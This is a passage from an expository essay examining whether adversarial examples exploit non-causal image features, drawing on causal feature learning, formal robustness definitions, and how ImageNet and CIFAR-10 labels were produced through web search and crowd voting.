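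S can have a single value even when there is confounding, so a single value does not rule confounding out. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of an image that is either all black or all white. Suppose, for illustration, that T follows white images 76% of the time and black images 24% of the time, but that after editing the figures are 60% and 40%. Both sets of figures divide the images into the same two groups, so S has only one value, yet more than half of the observed difference comes from a confounder. C itself can therefore carry predictive information that is not causal.

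### A texture that predicts the answer but does not cause it

Even if annotation labels have no spurious correlate, a feature can predict them without causing them. In an invented example, an annotator sorts pictures into cats and dogs by shape alone. The animal's texture, meaning the fine pattern of its fur, matches its shape in 95% of the images.

| Shape | Texture | Share of images | Annotator's answer | Answer from texture alone |
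|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 47.5% | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Dog | 47.5% | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Dog | 2.5% | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Cat | 2.5% | Dog | Cat |

Texture predicts the label with 95% accuracy, but only because cats usually have cat fur. If someone edits an image to give a cat-shaped animal the fur of a dog, the annotator still answers "cat". By this editing test, texture is not a causal feature of the label, even though it is in the pixels, which are all the annotator saw. The visual cause C is the shape. Texture isn't the spurious correlate S either, because it doesn't help predict the answer once we know the shape.

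This answers the puzzle about annotation labels: "non-causal" has a clear meaning even when the pixels are the only thing that reaches the annotator.

The example also shows how a network can come to rely on a non-causal feature even when the labels have no errors. Suppose the network recognises texture perfectly but gets the shape right only 90% of the time. It will classify about 95% of the images correctly if it follows texture, and about 90% if it follows shape. Using both is no better than using texture alone if its shape errors are independent of texture. When the texture seems to be a cat's and the shape a dog's, texture is still right about twice as often as shape, because the network is more likely to have misread the shape of an ordinary cat (95% × 10% = 9.5%) than to have correctly read the shape of a dog with misleading fur (5% × 90% = 4.5%).

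The network is therefore most accurate when it always follows texture, so an attacker who edits the texture can change the network's answer without changing the annotator's. Following shape would be more accurate if the network could identify shape correctly more than 95% of the time. Its reliance on texture therefore comes partly from its limits and partly from the images.

### Images that never occur

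Now suppose that texture matches shape in 100% of the images. Then two of the four types never occur, and the rules "answer by shape" and "answer by texture" give the same answer for every image. No amount of such data can show which rule the annotator follows. A network that learned the texture rule would make no mistakes in training or on test images from the same source.

An annotator's rule still determines how they would label a picture of a cat with a dog's fur painted on, and anyone can make the picture and ask them. But the equation P(T | man(I)) = P(T | I) doesn't give the label, because the picture lies outside the support of the dataset. As Chalupka notes in another example, a conditional probability is undefined where there are no data, so P(T | I) has no value. The Causal Coarsening Theorem has the same limit, because testing one image from each observational group provides no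 information about an image that belongs to none of them.

A near-perfect match between shape and texture is almost as bad in practice as a perfect one. If the two agree in 99.99% of images, a dataset of 50,000 images has about five in which they disagree. If annotators also make careless mistakes on 1% of the images, about 500 labels contradict both shape and texture, and the five informative images hardly affect training.

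Giving an adversarially altered photograph outside the support the original's label assumes that an annotator would still give the same answer. Chalupka and colleagues avoided this assumption in their digit experiment by asking people to label the altered images.

### Edits that change more than one feature

In the cat-and-dog example, an editor can change shape and texture separately, but this may not be possible with real features. Chalupka and colleagues point out that two features of an image, such as its average brightness and the presence of a certain shape, may involve the same pixels, whereas smoking and lung cancer are in different places. They therefore define an intervention on C as an edit that changes the value of C but not the value of S.

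Sometimes no edit can change one feature of an image without changing another. If every column is a vertical bar, the image is completely black and every row is a horizontal bar, so removing the horizontal bars also removes at least one vertical bar. Physical constraints usually restrict experiments on other things much more, so Chalupka and colleagues do not see this as a special problem for images. But it matters for claims about single features, and the features that trained networks rely on may overlap in ways that are harder to see.

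Whether texture seems to cause an annotator's answer can depend on how the texture is edited. In a photograph of a long-haired cat, for example, the fur also forms the outline of the ears. Repainting only the fur inside the cat's outline might leave the annotators' answers unchanged, while smoothing the texture of the whole picture would also blur the ears and might change some answers.

Chalupka discusses a similar case in medicine, where doctors used to treat total cholesterol as a risk factor for heart disease, but it is the sum of two types that affect the heart differently. Advice to lower total cholesterol is ambiguous because the result depends on which type goes down. To rule out this ambiguity, Chalupka requires each value of a causal variable to have one definite effect, regardless of the underlying details. C meets this requirement automatically because it groups images by their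 effects, but "texture" does not meet it until someone specifies how to edit the texture and what to hold fixed.

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes that the effect of interest must be well defined and that the intervention must be a suitable means of identifying it. Smoothing the whole picture is not a suitable means of identifying the effect of texture when shape is held fixed.

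### The cause is the whole answer function

For annotation labels, the value of the visual cause for an image is P(T | man(I)), the probability that an annotator shown the image gives a certain answer. The visual cause of the answer "cat" is therefore how likely annotators are to call the image a cat. We can use this definition to determine which whole images have the same effect on the answer, but not whether annotators rely on ears, outlines or fur. The visual cause C had a simple description in the bars example only because Chalupka and colleagues built the example that way.

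Taken literally, the definition also separates images that most people would treat alike. If 97.0% of annotators would call one picture a cat and 97.1% would say the same of another, the two belong to different causal groups. Almost any change to the pixels may slightly alter real answers, in which case there would be nearly as many groups as images, and almost every feature would be slightly causal. Chalupka accepts that a visual cause may be barely coarser than the pixels. Kinney and Watson, in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020), object that the method ignores practical considerations, so it sometimes merges states that a decision-maker needs to distinguish and sometimes separates states that could safely be merged. They propose a "pragmatic" version. For adversarial examples, someone would have to decide how large a change in people's answers matters.

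To split C into named parts, we also have to choose which variables describe the images. We could describe the cat and dog pictures by texture and "match", which is whether the shape agrees with the texture, instead of by shape and texture. Either pair of variables identifies all four types of image. To change the texture while holding the match fixed, an editor has to turn a cat with cat fur into a dog with dog fur. This changes the annotator's answer, so texture now counts as a cause, even though the annotator and the images are the same, because we are holding match fixed instead of shape.

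Philosophers have studied the general form of this problem. *Green and grue causal variables* starts from an earlier result that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that there is no single correct set. The article extends this result to a broad class of linear models, then considers whether preferring simpler systems or variables that people can intervene on could narrow the choice. Both preferences seem to favour shape and texture here. The annotator's answer depends on shape alone when the variables are shape and texture, but on both variables when they are texture and match. Repainting fur is also easier than replacing the whole animal.

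Researchers who study images as causes often decide in advance which features can change. In one experiment in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), the images are MNIST digits rotated by up to 70 degrees in either direction, and a formula gives each image a score. Rotating a digit 30 degrees in the positive direction raises its score by 3 points if the digit is odd and lowers it by 3 if it is even. The analysis treats the digit's identity as fixed content and its style, including the rotation, as changeable. The researchers chose this division, which is sensible but not determined by the pixels.

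C also depends on the annotator. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits that were ambiguous to networks or that different networks classified differently, for instance as a 3 and a 7. Their final dataset contains 116,715 answers from 246 people to 19,943 images, and people disagreed noticeably on more than half of the images. Networks adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person's choices on these images about 5% better than a network adjusted to the whole group, and the adjustment improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

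Wei and colleagues then made images of digits for 18 particular pairs of people, intending the two people in each pair to see different digits. The share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points compared with the earlier images. Among the images that did split a pair, the share in which each person saw the digit meant for them rose by about 12 points. These effects are modest, but they suggest that some differences between viewers are stable enough to exploit. If so, an edit could change one annotator's label without changing another's. For a dataset with many annotators, P(T | man(I)) is an average over all of them, so a feature that matters to only a few will have a small effect on it.

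### Two meanings of "used by perception"

Saying that "non-causal" means "not used by human perception" is ambiguous because the definition works for any behaviour T, and Chalupka applies it to both a neuron's firing and a person's answer about a digit. A feature might be the visual cause of the neuron's firing and have no effect on the person's answer.

"Used by perception" could mean that changing the feature changes the annotator's answer, or that the visual system processes the feature before the annotator answers. A feature used in the first sense is also used in the second, because anything in the picture that changes the answer must have passed through the visual system. The reverse does not hold, since someone who sorts animals by shape may see the fur clearly, and even be able to describe it, without letting it affect the answer.

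A feature of an image can cause neural activity without causing the annotator's answer. In a simulation in Chalupka's thesis, 100 simulated neurons respond to images of bars. The simulation follows a proposal in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) for cases where nobody has specified the effect in advance. A horizontal bar sets off a single pulse of joint activity 80% of the time, and a vertical bar sets off a rhythm of 30 beats per second, also 80% of the time. Both bars therefore cause neural activity. If a person's spoken answer depended only on the pulse, the vertical bar would still drive the rhythm, but removing it from the image would not change the answer.

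The editing test for annotation labels uses the first sense, because the label records only the answer. Tang and colleagues seem to mean something closer to the second when they suppose that a mechanism in human vision deliberately ignores certain features, since a mechanism may have to detect a feature before discarding it. If brain recordings showed neurons responding to a faint texture, the texture would be used in the second sense. To find out whether the texture causes the label, someone would still have to edit it and ask the annotator again.

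## Is it true by definition that adversarial examples use non-causal features?

An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer but is supposed to leave people's answers unchanged. If a causal feature is one whose change alters an annotator's answer, it seems to follow, without any experiment, that the perturbation changed only non-causal features. The claim that networks are vulnerable because they use non-causal features would then be true by definition. Several theories of robustness include the human judge in their definitions, which makes it possible to check how much follows from the definitions alone.

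### Two judges with different features

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, compare a trained classifier with an "oracle", the process that produces the correct labels for a task. For images, the oracle is often a group of annotators. For files that may contain malware, it can be a machine that opens each file and monitors what it does. They assume that the oracle makes no random errors.

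In their model, the classifier and the annotator each extract features from an image, then apply a simple rule to them. Each also has its own measure of how different two images are. For the annotator, the distance between images x and x′ is d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)), where g₂ extracts the annotator's features and d₂ compares them. This distance reflects only differences that matter for the task. For example, someone deciding whether a scan shows a 0 does not need to consider the background pixels.

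An adversarial example x′ made from x then has to meet three conditions:

- The classifier gives x and x′ different answers.
- The annotator gives them the same answer.
- The two images are close together in the annotator's features.

None of these conditions limits how much the pixels can change. The annotator in the earlier example sorts cats and dogs by shape alone, so repainting a cat with a dog's fur does not move the picture in this annotator's features. If a network classifies by texture, the repainted cat is an adversarial example, even though anyone would notice the new fur. People can easily see some changes that make no difference to their answer, although Wang and colleagues describe adversarial changes as almost imperceptible to the oracle.

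They call a classifier "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same answer to two images that are close together for the annotator and get the same answer from the annotator. Their central theorem gives a condition for this. Images that are close in the annotator's features must also be close in the classifier's:

d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ ⇒ d₁(g₁(x), g₁(x′)) < δ₁

Here g₁ and d₁ are the classifier's features and distance, and δ₁ and δ₂ are small numbers that define "close". The theorem assumes that, with probability 1, the classifier gives the same answer to images that are close in its own features.

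Wang and colleagues conclude that a single unnecessary feature can prevent strong robustness, however accurate the classifier is. Suppose, for example, that shape and texture each run from −1 for a typical dog to +1 for a typical cat. The annotator answers "cat" when shape is above zero, and the network answers "cat" when shape plus texture is above zero. The network gives a cat with a shape of 0.8 and a texture of 0.6 a score of 1.4. If an attacker changes the texture to −1, the score falls to −0.2 and the network answers "dog". The annotator still answers "cat", because the shape hasn't changed. The network can still be accurate on ordinary pictures, because shape and texture usually agree.

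Comparing the two sets of features gives four cases.

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the annotator's, plus others | No | No |
| All of the annotator's, plus others | No | Yes |
| Exactly the annotator's | Yes | Yes |
| Only some of the annotator's, and no others | Yes | No |

The second row is the theory's explanation of adversarial examples. Its "unnecessary" features are close to non-causal features of an annotation label, but the result holds only if the extra feature affects the classifier's answer. Wang and colleagues mention a classifier that gives every image the same answer, which is robust but useless whatever features it extracts.

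The result also assumes that the attacker can change the extra feature by any amount. If a small change to the pixels could only lower the texture from 0.6 to 0.2, the network's score would still be 1.0 and its answer would still be "cat". An unnecessary feature therefore does not always make a network vulnerable when perturbations are limited to a size such as 8/255. This fits the earlier experiment, in which networks relied on a spurious colour that small perturbations could not undo.

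Finally, the theorem's assumption excludes failures in which a network uses the same features as the annotator but a slightly different threshold. Suppose a network uses shape alone, like the annotator, but answers "cat" only when shape is above 0.1. An edit that lowers shape from 0.12 to 0.08 changes the network's answer but not the annotator's, even though the network uses no unnecessary features.

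### Which answer counts as correct

Experiments usually compare a network's answer on an altered image with the original's label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls this the "corrupted-input" definition and prefers an "error-region" definition, which uses the correct label of the altered image. If h is the classifier and c gives the correct labels, the two definitions of an error are:

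corrupted input: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The two definitions disagree when the alteration changes the correct label. A classifier identical to c can never be wrong under the second definition, but it counts as wrong under the first when its answer changes with the correct label.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) objects to the usual definition for this reason. If two very similar images have different true labels, any classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere between them, and the usual definition counts it as fragile. Earlier researchers had concluded that no classifier could be both accurate and robust, although people seem to be both. The paper traces much of this conflict to the definition.

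Their own definition compares the classifier with a "base classifier", which for images is human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if both gave the original image the same label and the perturbation changes the classifier's label but not the base classifier's. If the classifier was already wrong about the original image, its mistake is an ordinary error.

Suppose the base classifier is also the best possible predictor of the labels, as a person may be when people supply the labels. Suggala and colleagues prove that minimising ordinary and adversarial errors together then yields a classifier that is as accurate as possible on ordinary images. The two goals do not conflict in this case because the base classifier cannot disagree with itself and so makes no adversarial errors.

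The theorem does not guarantee that a network will find such a classifier from the available images, because a texture rule may fit those images as well as a shape rule does. Suggala and colleagues still think adversarial training is needed.

Some definitions leave out human judgment. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake, and people often wrongly assume that they must differ from human judgment by definition. Under that definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for a human.

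To say that a person made a mistake, we need a standard other than people's answers, such as what was in front of the camera. With this standard, it is no longer true by definition that adversarial perturbations leave people's answers unchanged. But editing the image doesn't change what was in front of the camera, so avoiding the circularity this way also means giving up the distinction between causal and non-causal features of the image.

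### The circularity argument

With the annotator in the definition, the argument is short:

1. A feature is causal if changing it changes the annotator's answer.
2. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but not the annotator's.
3. So the network responded to a change that made no difference to the annotator.
4. So the network relies on a non-causal feature.

The first two steps are definitions. If the other two follow from them, the conclusion holds for every network and dataset, including networks with random weights, so it can't help explain why trained networks are vulnerable.

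The distinction between robust and non-robust features rests on a similar assumption. In a blog post about their paper, Ilyas and colleagues explain that they consider only perturbations that do not affect human classification, so "we expect humans to rely solely on robust features". They based this expectation on their choice of perturbations and did not test it on people. In the paper, they say that the robust features of a slightly altered image still go with its original class "by definition", and that people still recognise that class.

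Tang and colleagues call this approach "circular reasoning" because researchers who use adversarial examples to tell robust from non-robust features can only describe the non-robust ones as adversarial perturbations. They look for an independent definition in causal theory. They define the confounding effect as the difference between P(Y | X), the prediction given the image, and P(Y | do(X)), the causal effect of the image. In their account, attackers exploit this effect.

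However, they also stipulate that a valid perturbation leaves P(Y | do(X)) unchanged, because it must not alter the image's meaning. They call any other change "poisoning" and exclude it. Suppose an attack raises the network's probability for "gibbon" from 10% to 90%, and the causal part is 10% before and after. The confounding effect then rises from 0 to 80 percentage points by subtraction alone. The result would be the same if the network had a single faulty value that reacted to one pixel, so their alternative is circular in much the same way.

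### What does not follow from the definitions

Step 3 of the argument is true by definition, but step 4 is a stronger claim. The network responded to a change that made no difference to the annotator on this occasion, but the same feature may make a difference on other occasions. For example, the network that draws its line at a shape of 0.1 relies only on shape, which is a causal feature, and still misclassifies an image near that line.

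An annotator can also use a feature that does not decide the answer for clear pictures. Suppose an annotator answers "cat" when 0.8 × shape + 0.2 × texture is above zero, where texture is 1 for cat fur and −1 for dog fur. For a clear picture of a cat with a shape of 1, the score is 1.0 with cat fur and 0.6 with dog fur, so the answer is "cat" either way. For a blurred picture with a shape of 0.1, the score is 0.28 with cat fur and −0.12 with dog fur, so the answer depends on the texture. A perturbation that leaves people's answers to clear pictures unchanged may therefore alter a feature they rely on when a picture is poor. So even if no permitted change affects people's answers in an experiment, they may still use features that are not robust.

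In a published discussion of the work by Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh pointed out another problem with the formal definition of a non-robust feature. A feature can be the sum of a robust part that predicts the label and a fragile part that doesn't. Suppose the robust part is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. The fragile part is unrelated to the label and averages zero, but a small perturbation can move it by 3 in either direction. The feature times the label then averages 1 without an attack and −2 in the worst case. The feature therefore counts as predictive and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the robust part, which may well be something people use.

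Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that their definition allows such features. They argue that these features cannot explain the results of their relabelling experiment, because an attack would flip only the useless part of each feature. A network trained on the attacked images would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label, so it would do badly on ordinary images.

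Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on which perturbations researchers permit. Suppose the product of a feature and the label averages 0.3, and each extra 1/255 of permitted perturbation lets an attacker lower that average by 0.03. The worst-case average is 0.06 at a limit of 8/255 and −0.18 at 16/255, so the feature is robust at the first limit and non-robust at the second. Annotators respond to the feature in the same way whichever limit a researcher chooses, so "non-robust" cannot simply mean "non-causal".

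Some writers use "non-robust" to mean "invisible to people", but the two are not equivalent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains non-robust features as ones that humans cannot recognise, perhaps because our eyes are not sharp enough or because we cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. These are claims about human vision, and they could be false for a feature that meets the formal definition.

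*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are "entangled" with the patterns behind robust features, while others respond to artifacts of the dataset that are independent of anything robust. An entangled pattern might be a tiny piece of a larger shape that people use, so changing the piece might have no effect on an annotator even though changing the whole shape would. We cannot tell from the definitions which kind of pattern a given perturbation has changed.

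### What experiments can still decide

Knowing that a perturbation changed something the annotator ignored doesn't settle whether that feature predicts labels in natural images. Engstrom and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In one, a network gives a large weight to a pattern that is useless on new images, perhaps because it had too few training examples, and an attacker changes the network's answer by changing the pattern slightly. In the other, the attacker flips a feature that does help classify new images. The annotator gives the same answer in both, so the definitions don't distinguish them.

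In the first case, more data or a better training method might both remove the weakness and make the network more accurate. In the second, the network would have to do without useful information. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the second case accounts for at least part of the problem, because networks trained on perturbed images with deliberately wrong labels learned enough from the perturbations to classify ordinary images.

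Their claim could have been false, and for some perturbations it is. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. His perturbations still fit the definition in the circularity argument, since they change a network's answer but not a person's. So an adversarial example does not have to use a predictive feature, causal or not.

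Whether different networks learn the same features is also an empirical question. Wang and colleagues suggest that they often do, and that this is why a perturbation made for one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar explanation. They found that the types of network that learned most from perturbations made for one network were also the types those perturbations fooled most often. We could not predict this just from knowing that networks differ from people, because each network could differ in its own way.

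Researchers can avoid the circularity by deciding which features are causal before attacking the network. Tang and colleagues did this with an artificial dataset in which geometric shapes determined the class and blocks of colour were only correlated with it. When they attacked a network trained in the ordinary way, the perturbations mainly altered the colour blocks. An attacker had to alter the shapes to fool a network trained with their own method, which is meant to suppress confounding patterns. The experiment could have turned out otherwise, so it is better evidence than their general definition. But they chose colours that a network could easily learn, and the causal features of natural photographs are not known in advance.

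### Inherited labels are guesses about annotators

The second step of the circularity argument is that the annotator's answer did not change. In most experiments, no annotator is asked to label the altered image. Researchers reuse the original's label, which assumes that an annotator would have given the same answer if shown the altered image instead of the original. They are therefore assuming the result of the editing test without running it.

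Suggala and colleagues state a condition under which the claim is safe. Practically every image must have a margin around it, at least as wide as the permitted change, within which the best possible labelling rule gives the same answer. They prove that, under this condition, both the usual definition and their own lead to classifiers that are as accurate as possible on ordinary images. It is hard to know how wide the margin is for people.

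*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain et al., 2022) divides the permitted altered versions of an image into two sets. A person would probably give the "oracle-invariant" images the same label as the original, but would not give that label to the "oracle-sensitive" ones. The division doesn't depend on any network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the paper regards changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255 both kinds of image occur, and at 32/255 attacks often change what people would see.

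They show a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. Standard adversarial training still teaches the network to label it "frog", which conflicts with what the network learns from real deer. When they raised the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on untouched images fell from 81.1% to 64.9% with the standard method, and by about 5 to 9 percentage points with three others. They blame the conflicting labels, which is plausible, but training against stronger attacks may also be harder even when all the labels are right.

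Whether an altered image is oracle-invariant or oracle-sensitive depends on more than the size of the change. Attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to make the picture look like another class, while other attacks of the same size may leave it recognisable. Ideally, a network's prediction would stay the same for oracle-invariant images and match the human answer for oracle-sensitive ones. Since it is too expensive to have people label images during training, Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own predictions instead. For larger changes, they train it towards a mixture of its predictions for the original and for a more strongly altered version. This mixture is still a guess about what people would say, though it may be a better one than the inherited label.

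### Changes that people see and the network ignores

If an inherited label is wrong, a network can fail by keeping its original answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance-based adversarial example, and calls the more familiar kind sensitivity-based. Changing an image that the network first classified correctly therefore has four possible results: these two failures and two cases in which the network does nothing wrong.

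| | Network keeps its answer | Network changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator keeps the answer | Correct | Sensitivity-based error |
| Annotator changes the answer | Invariance-based error | Correct if both give the same new answer |

In the bottom row, an experiment that relies on inherited labels counts the invariance-based error as a success. It also counts a change in the network's answer as a failure, even when the new answer matches the annotator's.

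Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Networks that were robust to such changes still classified it as a 3. To produce more examples, they wrote a program that takes a digit, searches the training data for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and uses the difference between the two to alter the original. They also made some alterations by hand. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label.

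With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the program succeeded for 21% of the digits and the manual method for 26%. At a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. None of the unaltered digits got a new label.

They then tested a network that, for 87% of the test digits, provably gives the original's label to every version within the 0.4 limit. The proof was correct, but it concerned the label inherited from the original, not the label people give the altered digit. On the altered digits, the network agreed with people in 60% of cases for the program's images and only 12% for the handmade ones.

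A network can ignore a change that turns one digit into another by rounding each pixel to black or white. At a limit of 0.4, a black pixel can rise only from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall only from 1 to 0.6, so rounding would recover most of the original digit, while people would see the new grey strokes. The rounded digit is a robust feature at this limit, and it predicts the labels of ordinary scans very well, but it misses changes that affect people's answers. Tramèr and colleagues call such features "overly-robust". Whether a feature is robust therefore doesn't determine whether people use it.

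The limit of 0.4 is almost thirteen times 8/255, so these results do not show that inherited labels are often wrong in the usual experiments on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits because researchers had achieved strong robustness only on those images. They found that even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 made more invariance-based errors than undefended ones.

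A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify any new image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Researchers therefore cannot expect a simple limit on pixel changes to match exactly the point where an annotator's answer would change.

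The network that still outputs "3" is wrong only if the label records how an annotator reads the altered image, rather than which digit the writer intended.

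## How labels were made in real image datasets

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled photographs, a search engine attached a word to each picture before any annotator saw it. Annotators then accepted or rejected that word instead of naming what the picture showed, so the labels did not come solely from people judging pixels.

### A word, a search and a vote

The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the dataset's makers took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed each class's synonyms into several image search engines. Each search returned at most about a thousand pictures, so they also tried longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet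 greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into languages including Chinese and Spanish. The search engines were Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, according to *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023).

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked the results. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures for one class, with the class's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every picture that contained an object of that class. An image entered the dataset only if a convincing majority selected it. The number of votes required depended on the class, because people agree more readily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat.

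CIFAR-10 took its images from Tiny Images, a larger collection that recorded the search term used to find each picture. Paid students were each given one class and removed the wrong pictures from those found with the class name or a narrower term, such as "frigate" for "ship". They were told to keep a picture of a partly hidden object only if they thought they might have named it correctly without already knowing the class. The makers evidently realised that the class name could influence what the students saw.

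Checking made the labels much more accurate. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gathered 1.45 million images for 100 ImageNet classes using only search words. In inspected samples, only 10% to 50% of the labels were right, depending on the class. ImageNet's makers found five errors when they checked 1,500 of their test images, although later studies found many more.

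*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) reports that most large classification datasets were made by searching the web for images and then checking the results, so the records of how ImageNet was made are probably a good guide to many other datasets.

### The label is the word that found the picture

Suppose a search for "cat" finds a photograph of a cat, and someone replaces the cat with a dog before the workers see it. The workers are asked only whether the picture shows a cat, so they reject it rather than label it "dog". For ImageNet, the editing test therefore has three possible results: the label stays the same, the label changes, or the picture drops out of the dataset.

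The search word influences which pictures the engine returns, and it also appears in the question that the annotator answers. This makes it a confounder:

image ← search word → annotator's answer, with image → annotator's answer

The question each annotator received depended on how the dataset makers had found the picture, so Chalupka and colleagues' argument that standard vision datasets are free of confounding fails here.

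We can write down how likely an image in the dataset is to have a certain word as its label. For an image x and a word w, and with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

P(label is w | x is in the dataset) ∝ P(w) × P(x | w) × P(accept | x, w)

Here P(w) is how often the makers searched for w, P(x | w) is the chance that this search returned x, and the last factor is the chance that annotators accepted the result. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for laptop and notebook computers. Suppose annotators would accept a certain picture under either name 90% of the time, and the makers searched for both names equally often, but the "laptop" search was four times as likely to return the picture. The label is then "laptop" with probability 80%. The annotators' acceptance rates cancel out, so this probability depends only on how likely each search was to return the picture. If one search returned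 more advertising photographs than the other, a plain white background would help predict the label without affecting any annotator's answer.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier study that found groups of duplicate images in ImageNet in which the copies had different labels. This is direct evidence that the pixels do not determine the label, because no function of the pixels can give identical images different labels.

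In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found that for some pairs of classes, annotators regularly accepted both names for the same picture, yet networks predicted the dataset's label well, probably because the search engine had already separated the two classes correctly. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, for instance, and most people cannot tell them all apart. If a photographer correctly named the breed in the caption, the search could find the right dog, and annotators would accept the label without being able to check it. A network could then learn real differences between the breeds that played no part in the annotators' decisions. For other pairs, none of the networks did much better than chance, probably because the search had mixed up the pictures and annotators had not noticed.

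Tsipras and colleagues also found that 2,156 of the 10,000 images they studied contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. Networks still predicted ImageNet's label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, a picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often shows a soldier whose uniform is more prominent. "Military uniform" is also a class, but pictures found by searching for it rarely include the helmet, so a network gains accuracy by answering "pickelhaube" whenever it detects one. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that networks use features that people do not consider salient. In this case, though, people can see the helmet but cannot tell from the picture that someone found it by searching for the helmet.

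### Choosing pictures by caption or by sight

Besides checking labels, the annotators affected what a typical picture of each class looks like. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, studied this by rebuilding ImageNet without annotators. They started from LAION-400M, which contains 400 million web images paired with their accompanying text. They selected pictures only by this text, which had to contain one of the class's names and closely match the class's name and definition. The second condition was necessary because some names have other meanings. For example, "puma" is a name for the cougar but usually refers to a brand on the web. They also removed pictures that matched several classes or had the class's name written in them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

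They explain the difference between the two datasets with two causal diagrams. In both, the class causes the image and its caption, as in the anticausal view of handwritten digits. The diagrams differ in what determines whether a picture is selected:

LAIONet: caption → selection

ImageNet: caption → selection ← image

Selection for LAIONet depends only on a picture's caption. Selection for ImageNet can also depend on how the picture looks, so two pictures with the same caption can have different chances of being selected. The pictures in ImageNet may therefore be unusual examples of their class.

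Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet. The new pictures did not seem inherently harder, since the accuracy of CLIP, which matches images with text, differed by only about 2% between the datasets. (CLIP may have had an advantage on LAIONet, because Shirali and Hardt used it to compare the captions with the class definitions.) But in almost two thirds of the classes, the new pictures were more varied than ImageNet's, and the networks did worse in classes where this difference was larger.

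The best evidence that annotators reduced the variety comes from a test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The researchers repeated ImageNet's procedure with new pictures from Flickr and recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it for its class. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the old ones, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers used only the easiest candidates. On CIFAR-10, where two of the researchers replaced the student labellers, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

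Shirali and Hardt compared three versions of the new ImageNet test set, with average selection frequencies of 73%, 85% and 93%. At higher frequencies, the pictures within each class were more alike and the set was closer to the original ImageNet. The 73% version was about as varied as LAIONet. Stricter voting therefore seems to make the pictures within a class more uniform.

Two other comparisons support the arrow from image to selection. Other researchers had recovered the original captions of about a third of ImageNet's pictures, and some of these captions fitted many other classes better than the picture's own class. When Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for pictures with nearly the same captions, the results were still more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes. Neither comparison shows that annotators were responsible, because the recovered captions may lack some of the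 text that the search engines used, and the engines may also have used the pictures' appearance.

Selecting images by sight could make it harder for a network to learn which features matter to people. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, an animal's fur matched its shape in 95% of pictures. Suppose annotators accept 95% of the matching pictures but only 40% of the others, because an animal with the wrong fur looks odd. Fur and shape then match in about 98% of the accepted pictures. The annotators have rejected most of the pictures from which the network could have learned to tell shape from fur. Shirali and Hardt did not measure textures, so we don't know whether this happened in ImageNet.

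### The answer depends on the question

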